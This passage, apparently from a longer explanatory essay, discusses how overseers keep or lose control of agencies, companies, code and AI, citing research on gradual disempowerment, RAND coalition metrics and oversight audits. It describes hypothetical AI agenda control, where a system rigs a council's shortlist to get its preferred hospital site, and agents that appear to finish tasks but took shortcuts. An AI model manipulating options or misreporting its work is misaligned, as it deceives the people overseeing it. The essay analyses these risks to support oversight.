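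Even if the minister caused the fall in the north, she may have done it by dismissing 40% of the inspectors. The next minister, who wants 100 cases again, would then have to recruit and train new ones, which could take years. A single cut therefore tests only whether a minister can lower the number of cases, not whether she can raise it again. Moe made a similar point about budgets. Congress can punish an agency by cutting its funds, but if the agency enforces a law too little, the cut makes the problem worse.

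A minister could test whether local offices still follow her direction, without waiting for an election, by asking some of them, chosen at random, to bring more cases for six months and others to bring fewer. The same method can be used on an AI agent by choosing its commands at random. The minister's test would work only if the offices didn't realise they were being tested, and it would be unfair to the factories.

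### The Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan and Trump

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, determined to reduce regulation. In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, Wood (1988) studied the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of air pollution law between 1977 and 1985. He concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what they want.

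Wikisum's *Wood* gives the sequence of events, though it comes from the same student notes and deserves the same caution. Wood used monthly counts of the EPA's monitoring and its actions against polluters. Activity jumped when Reagan took office, apparently because staff wanted to do as much as they could before he stopped them. It stayed high for several months after he replaced the agency's leaders, and fell only when large budget cuts that Congress had approved took effect in the 1982 financial year. In March 1983 the head of the EPA resigned amid criticism from Congress, and activity immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

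Reagan's appointments therefore gave him much less control than the budget did. But Congress had agreed to the budget, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the loss of money and how much from the staff realising that nobody in power was on their side. When Wood combined the monthly figures into yearly ones, the resistance disappeared from the data and the EPA seemed highly responsive to the president. Earlier studies had used yearly figures, which may be why they found so much obedience.

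The second Trump administration is a more recent case. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) counts the civil lawsuits the Justice Department filed for the EPA in the first year of each of four presidential terms. The Project campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it took these figures from court records.

| First year of | Civil lawsuits filed | Change from the row above |
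|---|---|---|
| Obama's second term (2013) | 127 | |
| Trump's first term (2017) | 86 | −32% |
| Biden's term (2021) | 67 | −22% |
| Trump's second term (2025) | 16 | −76% |

The number also fell under Joe Biden, who hardly wanted fewer lawsuits against polluters, so some of the decline has causes other than the president's wishes. If the average rate of decline between 2013 and 2021 had continued, there would have been about 49 lawsuits in 2025. The actual figure is a third of that, so the change of president probably had a large effect.

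Biden's figure may be low partly because a president can stop lawsuits faster than he can start them, since preparing one can take a year or more. Of the 40 cases settled in 2025, 33 had begun under earlier administrations, so settlements in a president's first year mostly reflect what his predecessors wanted. New filings are a better measure, although they also favour a president who wants fewer lawsuits.

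The choice of what to count matters just as much. Between the 2025 inauguration and the end of September, the EPA settled 1,648 administrative cases, which it handles without going to court. That was 35% more than in the same months under Biden, but it is weak evidence that enforcement grew. Administrative cases usually concern less serious violations, and nearly 40% of these involved two provisions, on accident-prevention plans and drinking water. Only half ended in a penalty, compared with 59% under Biden.

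The Environmental Integrity Project's yearly totals aren't enough to show that the EPA obeyed Trump where it had resisted Reagan. They could hide a few months of resistance, as yearly totals did in Wood's data, and they can't separate obedience from incapacity. In March 2025 a memo required a political appointee's approval for any enforcement action that would unduly burden energy production, and thousands of experienced staff left the EPA and the Justice Department. The next president can withdraw the memo in a day but can't bring back the staff as quickly.

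None of these figures measures air quality. According to Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025), air pollution fell even though enforcement had declined, partly because factories moved to China and gas replaced coal. Firms' compliance with the law matters most, and fear of the EPA is only one of their reasons to comply. A president may therefore firmly control the number of lawsuits but have much less control over pollution.

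Innes and Mitra (2015), in *Parties, politics, and regulation*, found a better comparison group by looking at close elections to Congress. Districts that elect Republicans differ from those that elect Democrats in many ways that might affect how often officials inspect factories. But when a candidate wins by a handful of votes, which party gets the seat is close to chance, so districts that Republicans barely won can be compared with districts they barely lost. Using Clean Air Act inspections from 1989 to 2005, Innes and Mitra found that new Republican representatives significantly reduced inspections of local polluters in their first year, compared with new Democrats.

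This is strong evidence of influence, although a single representative has no formal power to give inspectors orders. It is weaker evidence of control, because the study uses representatives' party to infer what they wanted. Some of the Republicans may have wanted clean air in their district and still got fewer inspections.

### Can a government steer a society at all?

These studies assume that an organisation can follow its overseer's wishes. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that politics could steer other parts of society in this way. He debated the question with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf at a congress in Darmstadt in 1988, and a German political science journal published both contributions the following year.

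Luhmann described modern society as a set of systems, such as the economy, law, science and politics, each of which operates in its own terms. The economy deals in payments, and the law in what is legal or illegal. A government can tax petrol, but the tax reaches the economy as a change in price, and firms and households respond to it as they would to any other price change. On this view, politics can steer only itself. It can disturb the economy, often severely, but the economy determines the effect. Watson and Brezovec make a very similar claim, that outsiders can only perturb a social system.

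Luhmann's description could be entirely right without ruling out control. If people reliably buy less petrol when it costs more, a finance minister who wants them to drive less can raise the tax on it. To show that steering is impossible, Luhmann would also have to show that people's responses are too unpredictable to learn, or that they change as soon as anyone relies on them. This is sometimes true, as when investors who expect a devaluation sell the currency before it happens, but it isn't true of everything a government does.

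Scharpf objected that only people and organisations act, not systems, and many people and organisations work in several systems at once. A trade union, for example, has members who want higher wages, lawyers who understand employment law, and leaders who negotiate with ministers. Governments can bargain with such organisations. Whether a government can steer the economy therefore depends on which organisations are involved and which institutions bind them, so researchers have to examine each case.

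He had done so for the economic crisis of the 1970s by comparing social democratic governments in Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany. Fighting inflation and unemployment together required wage restraint from the unions and expansion by whoever controlled spending and credit. Austria managed both and kept unemployment low. In West Germany the unions held back their wage demands, but the independent central bank kept money tight, and unemployment rose. In Britain the unions agreed to restraint but could not keep their members to it for long.

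Scharpf's argument is the stronger one for oversight, because it lets one ask which government could steer what, and when. Luhmann's is hard to test, since he could describe any success as the economy's own doing. Four countries are a small sample, though, and Scharpf thought the Austrian approach had largely stopped being available in the 1980s, when capital could move abroad more easily and international interest rates rose. Governments still had plenty of influence on their economies then, but they could no longer achieve an outcome that had once been within their reach.

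### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a non-profit organisation that controlled a commercial company. The board had clear formal control. It could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it.

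Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

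Altman's dismissal had an enormous effect on OpenAI, and the board intended part of it, since he did lose his job for a few days. But the board presumably wanted a working company under a different chief executive, and it failed to get one because it could appoint a successor but could not make the staff stay. It could perhaps have refused to reinstate Altman and let most of them leave, but that would have been closer to shutting the company down than to steering it.

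The directors also seem to have misjudged how the company would respond. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI's new board and found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It also found that the old board had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. The directors could not have learned from the record before that weekend that it would.

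Altman rejoined the board when the investigation ended. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its safety committee can stop a model's release.

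On paper, this gives the Foundation much the same power over the chief executive as the old board had, though it acts through the directors it appoints. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board at the time of the reorganisation, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. The 2023 reversal happened mainly because the staff could leave together and had somewhere to go, and the new terms do not change that. The safety committee's power may be more robust, because employees have less reason to resign over one withheld model than over the loss of a chief executive they support. If the committee had never refused a release that the company badly wanted, an outsider could not tell whether the company would obey a refusal or whether the committee was reluctant to issue one.

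### Tornado Cash

Organisations resist their overseers because the people in them can refuse or leave. Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, shows what can happen when nobody is left to refuse. It consists of *smart contracts*, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain and run by many independent computers. A user pays a fixed sum into a common pool and later withdraws the same sum to a new address. Because many people use the pool, an observer can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

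At first the developers could update the pools. In May 2020, after more than a thousand volunteers had helped to set up the cryptography, the developers gave up this power and the contracts became immutable. This meant that users no longer had to trust the developers, and that nobody could change the pools by stealing the developers' keys, but also that nobody could correct the pools.

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The website went offline, the code-hosting service GitHub removed the project's code, and use of the pools fell sharply. But the contracts ran as before and still accepted deposits from anyone who knew how to reach them. In this they resembled the southern inspectorate, but nobody had to wait a year to find out, because anyone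 could read in the code that it contained no way to alter or stop them.

Six users of the service sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block the "property" of foreign persons. The court held that the immutable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. It noted that anyone with an internet connection could still use them despite the sanctions. The Treasury's power depended on somebody having control, so it did not extend to these contracts. The court acknowledged the Treasury's concerns but said that updating the law was up to Congress.

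The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a federal judge in Texas barred it from reimposing them. In August 2025 a New York jury still convicted Roman Storm, one of the service's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Even a court that punishes Storm can't make him change the pools, because he gave up the ability to do so in 2020.

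## Can people keep influencing outcomes while losing the power to direct them?

Tornado Cash kept running under sanctions partly because it needed no staff. Economies and governments, by contrast, have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which lets those people bargain, stall or refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could gradually remove this need. People's votes and purchases would still have effects, but would do less and less to bring about what people wanted.

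### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, from implicit influence, which they consider more important. People have implicit influence because institutions depend on their work and judgement and can't neglect them for long. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

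In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them working for their own benefit, keep a complicated supply chain going. She can afford it because somebody pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. Hardly any of these people are trying to steer the economy, but they have the weak, unintended kind of control over it that Pettit says a people can have over its government. If AI systems did the work, most wages would disappear, along with much of the customers' influence on what firms produce.

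A state relies on its citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit says that states which don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic. The precedent is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This is a tendency with exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police, while a state with automated police would not.

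The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined its community tended to die out with it. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, the erratic character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Sydney did little actual harm, but users and newspapers wrote about it, later models learned from those texts, and a few lines of prompting can now produce the same character in other companies' models.

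No AI system has to seek power for any of this to happen. CBS News imagines a hammer manufacturer who has known his workers' families for years but dismisses the workers because a competitor's robots make cheaper hammers. Kulveit and colleagues expect armies and ministries to come under the same competitive pressure. They also expect firms to stop training people for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes AI more likely to do them.

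### Richer, with less say

People could lose influence while becoming better off. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, and contrast it with *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Suppose people account for 70% of all spending, and their spending grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10% (these figures are invented). After 30 years they spend 1.8 times as much, but the economy is 17 times as large, so their share has fallen to 7%. Their purchases have more effect than ever on the firms that still serve them, but hardly any on the other 93% of the economy.

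The first condition can turn into the second if scarce things become more expensive. If AI companies want land for data centres and power stations, and the price of land rises in step with the economy, people's money will buy only a tenth as much land as before. Food and housing need land, and cheap entertainment would not make up for losing them. People may stay comfortable with 7% of the spending if AI needs little land or the law reserves enough for them.

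### Would it be so bad, and could people stop it?

In a comment under Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett objects that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows, and that this need not be a bad thing. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example to argue that owning capital may not protect people's influence, since English landowners started from a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Both points can be true, but the landowners lost power within an economy that still depended on human beings, so we can learn little from their experience about an economy that does not.

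A more practical objection is that governments could tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for income while the government, funded by AI taxes, would no longer depend on their work. They similarly argue that states, markets and culture may not keep one another in check, because the links between them can also spread a problem. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. These arguments show how the safeguards could fail but not how likely that is.

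*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects more boldly that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and better decisions might increase their "effective control of the situation". This is quite possible under Chin and colleagues' definition, which concerns achieving one's goals, but it depends on whose goals the AI serves. For example, an AI system that faithfully serves a tobacco company makes that company stronger. People would also need a way to take decisions back if the alignment turned out to be slightly wrong.

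The same post raises the question of whether society could deal with these problems as they emerge. It could if they became visible while people could still respond, but when the overseer lost control of the agent that kept customer records, the records did not visibly change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by Kulveit and colleagues and similar accounts, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. Progress might stall if mass unemployment cut firms' sales or unrest stopped the building of data centres, and the delay could give people time to act. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has six core claims, which are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six together would have a 26% chance, which would still be very high for a permanent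 catastrophe.

### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, propose a way to measure part of this loss. Their model comes from *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same theory to design ways for the public to control AI collectively.

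The model describes decisions in terms of coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of these coalitions.

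Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The *distribution of decisive coalitions* describes which groups can settle a matter. The *minimal coalition size* is the smallest number of members needed to settle it. The *composition of minimal coalitions* describes who those members are, particularly how many are human. A hypothetical council shows how these can change.

| Who votes | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
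|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going from five people to three is an example of *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Giving seats to AI systems is *AI enfranchisement*. It changes the composition of the minimal coalitions but leaves their number and size the same. With two AI systems on the council, the three people can still settle a matter by themselves, but only if they all agree.

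People can have a lot of influence without being decisive. On the council with three AI systems, two people who agree need one more vote to win. If each AI system voted at random, the people would get that vote seven times in eight. If the three were copies of one model that always voted together, the people's votes would never change the result. The coalition counts are the same in both cases because they measure what a group can guarantee rather than what it usually gets.

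The model also has an end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". An AI system that decides everything fits this description, and so does a human dictator. So does a jury that must be unanimous, because no group smaller than all twelve members can decide anything. The end state therefore threatens human agency only if the coalition leaves most people out.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons why people might not recover from that end state. The AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason follows from the end state itself if "all choices" includes the choice of who decides and the coalition contains only AI systems. The other two are empirical claims that counting coalitions cannot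 establish.

To use the metrics, an analyst has to know who takes part in a decision, what the options are and which groups can settle it. This is easy for a council and much harder for an economy or a culture. The analyst must also decide how to count a councillor who always votes as an AI assistant suggests. Formally, that vote is human, and the analyst would need evidence about the councillor's judgement to show otherwise.

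### A shortlist of three

Moon and Boudreaux's third route, *agenda control*, needs no AI system with a vote. The AI determines which options people see.

Suppose a city has ten possible sites for a hospital, and its council votes on a shortlist of three that an AI system draws up. The councillors all rank the sites in the same order, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the AI has their ranking. If it is aiming for site 8, it can list sites 8, 9 and 10. The councillors then vote freely and unanimously for site 8. They could choose 9 or 10, but they have no reason to, so in practice only one outcome is possible. The AI can get any site from 1 to 8 chosen this way.

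The harm to the council depends on which options remain, and on who chose them and with what aim, rather than on being limited to three outcomes out of ten. If the AI lists sites 1, 2 and 3, the council still gets its favourite. Even if the AI picked three sites at random, the best of them would on average rank between second and third (2.75).

The councillors still influence the AI. If they change their minds and rank site 8 third, the AI can list it with any two of the seven sites they like less, so the shortlist may change but the outcome stays the same. Their wishes affect the outcome only if they rank site 8 in one of the last two places, because there are then no longer two sites they like less for the AI to list with it.

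Even a unanimous council cannot get site 1. An analyst would miss this problem if she looked only at the final vote instead of all ten sites, because every coalition that can win that vote is human.

Two changes to the rules would help. If the councillors could reject the whole list and keep the present hospital, which they liked less than site 4 but more than site 5, the AI could no longer get them to choose a new site worse than site 4. If they could add one site of their own, they would add site 1 and choose it. But they would have to know that site 1 exists, and Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options an AI excludes. The city could address this by publishing the full list of ten sites or having somebody else draw up a second shortlist from it.

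Companies already use AI to draw up options. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, a collaboration with the IT services company TCS, reports that organisations do better when AI gives them a set of choices instead of a single recommendation. An AI system may find options that nobody had considered. If the councillors knew of only two sites, a shortlist of three could give them more control.

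### What a low override rate means

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. He is more interested in the trends than in any single figure, because thousands of individually sensible decisions to delegate may together leave nobody deciding anything.

If staff at a benefits office start overriding a smaller share of an AI's recommendations, the recommendations could be getting better, or the staff could have stopped thinking about them.

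| | Good advice, alert reviewer | Poor advice, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 80 |

The offices can find out which case they are in by planting errors. If a supervisor slips in 50 recommendations she knows are wrong, the alert reviewer should catch nearly all of them and the inattentive one about 10. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors and has overridden 20 real ones has probably faced about 100, so about 80 got through. This estimate is rough with only 50 planted errors, and the reviewer could plausibly have faced anywhere from 60 to 180 real ones, but that range is easily narrow enough to tell the two offices apart.

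Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will measure only whether reviewers notice obvious mistakes. The supervisor also has to remove the errors before anyone loses a benefit and keep the reviewers from learning when she is testing them.

Another method is to have the reviewer decide some cases, chosen at random, before she sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose she disagrees with the AI in 12% of these cases but overrides it in only 2% when she sees its advice first. Then in about 10% of all cases, she is probably accepting a recommendation she would have rejected on her own. This measures how much she defers, but whether she is right to defer depends on who was correct in those cases. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

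The time a reviewer has to decide is informative mainly when it is short. A reviewer with one minute for a file that takes ten to read can't judge it properly, but one with an hour may still approve it without reading it.

The scope of an AI system's authority shows how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take it back. Suppose ten departments each plan to return to manual work if their AI system fails, and all ten plans rely on the same 20 experienced employees. An auditor who checked the plans one at a time would approve them all, because any one department could recover on its own, even though all ten could not recover at once.

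Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to humans, which requires it to keep its expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. Of all these indicators, this comes closest to measuring controllability. The organisation could run a department without AI for a week every year and record how many cases the staff handled and how many they got wrong. If the backlog grew each time, managers would have a warning they could not get from the override rate.

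They also suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The council with three people and two AI systems would meet a minimum of one, since no coalition could decide without at least one person. But if that person approves whatever the AI systems propose, the rule doesn't change the outcome. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. To be useful, such audits would have to test whether people make their own decisions, as well as count how many take part.

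### Losing the skill to oversee

Overseers get less practice once a machine does the work, as Bainbridge observed of earlier automation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. It also reports flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even when the information needed to catch the error was available. These studies demonstrate *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system that is usually right. They do not show that skill fades, because even a skilled pilot may fail to check.

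More direct evidence comes from a study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The centres had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the fall. But the fall is large, and it occurred when doctors were working without the system, as they would have to if they were its fallback.

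The loss can also affect people who never use the system. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who study a problem for their own benefit also add to the shared knowledge. If an AI agent gives them good enough answers, they study less, and the shared knowledge shrinks. The MIT Stone Center summarises the result as a "sweet spot", because moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit when AI is very accurate. The result is theoretical, comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and does not measure how much anyone has forgotten. It gives a reason why overseers might become scarce even if everyone chose sensibly what to learn.

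Better AI can weaken oversight and still reduce harm. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and its overseer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 10 errors, but the overseer is now out of practice and catches 20% of them, so 8 get through. The overseer has less control than before, but the public is better off as long as the errors are no more serious. If the better system made 30 errors instead of 10, 24 would get through, and the public would be worse off than with the original system.

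Practice alone may not be enough with AI agents, because an agent chooses its own route to a goal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Staff examined outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously, and an ordinary user in a hurry would skip that review. The fieldwork doesn't establish how often such failures occur, but it shows why checking only the final result may miss them.

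Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand the system well enough, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. An overseer who is formally responsible but lacks the means to supervise becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she could not have prevented.

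Passi and Singh recommend deliberate friction, meaning planned points where a person has to stop and examine the work. So does the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom CBS News interviewed. The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Both safeguards take time, so firms that adopt AI because of competition will also be tempted to drop them.

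### Did anyone ever have control?

A sceptic may reply that people can't lose control of technology or society on this scale because they never had it. For example, no one chose modern cities full of cars or the global financial system.

Control can be partial. Nobody planned the chemical industry as a whole, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and firms have since stopped making nearly all of them. Control can also exist at one level and not at another. A town council can close a street to traffic even though nobody decides how many cars the world builds. If the council loses that power, the town's residents lose some control, even if they had little to begin with.

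Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1. A high value requires that people can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but not that they supervise every action. They separate this number from the probability that people avoid losing their agency permanently. Suppose one society scores 0.4 for agency and has a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss, while another scores 0.7 and has a 60% chance. People in the second society have more influence today but are much more likely to lose their agency permanently. The sceptic's objection concerns only the first number, and even a society that scores 0.4 can lose the means of ever raising its score.

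In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that some kinds of control may be possible but thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. For existential risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is considering the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, where people may get only one chance. A benefits office that relies too much on its software can make many mistakes and correct them, so partial control is very useful there. It becomes less useful as mistakes become harder to reverse.

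Sceptics are right that the past is a poor ideal. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people. If nobody measures how far a government responds to its citizens before AI takes over much of its work, researchers won't be able to tell from a low figure afterwards whether citizens have lost influence or never had much.
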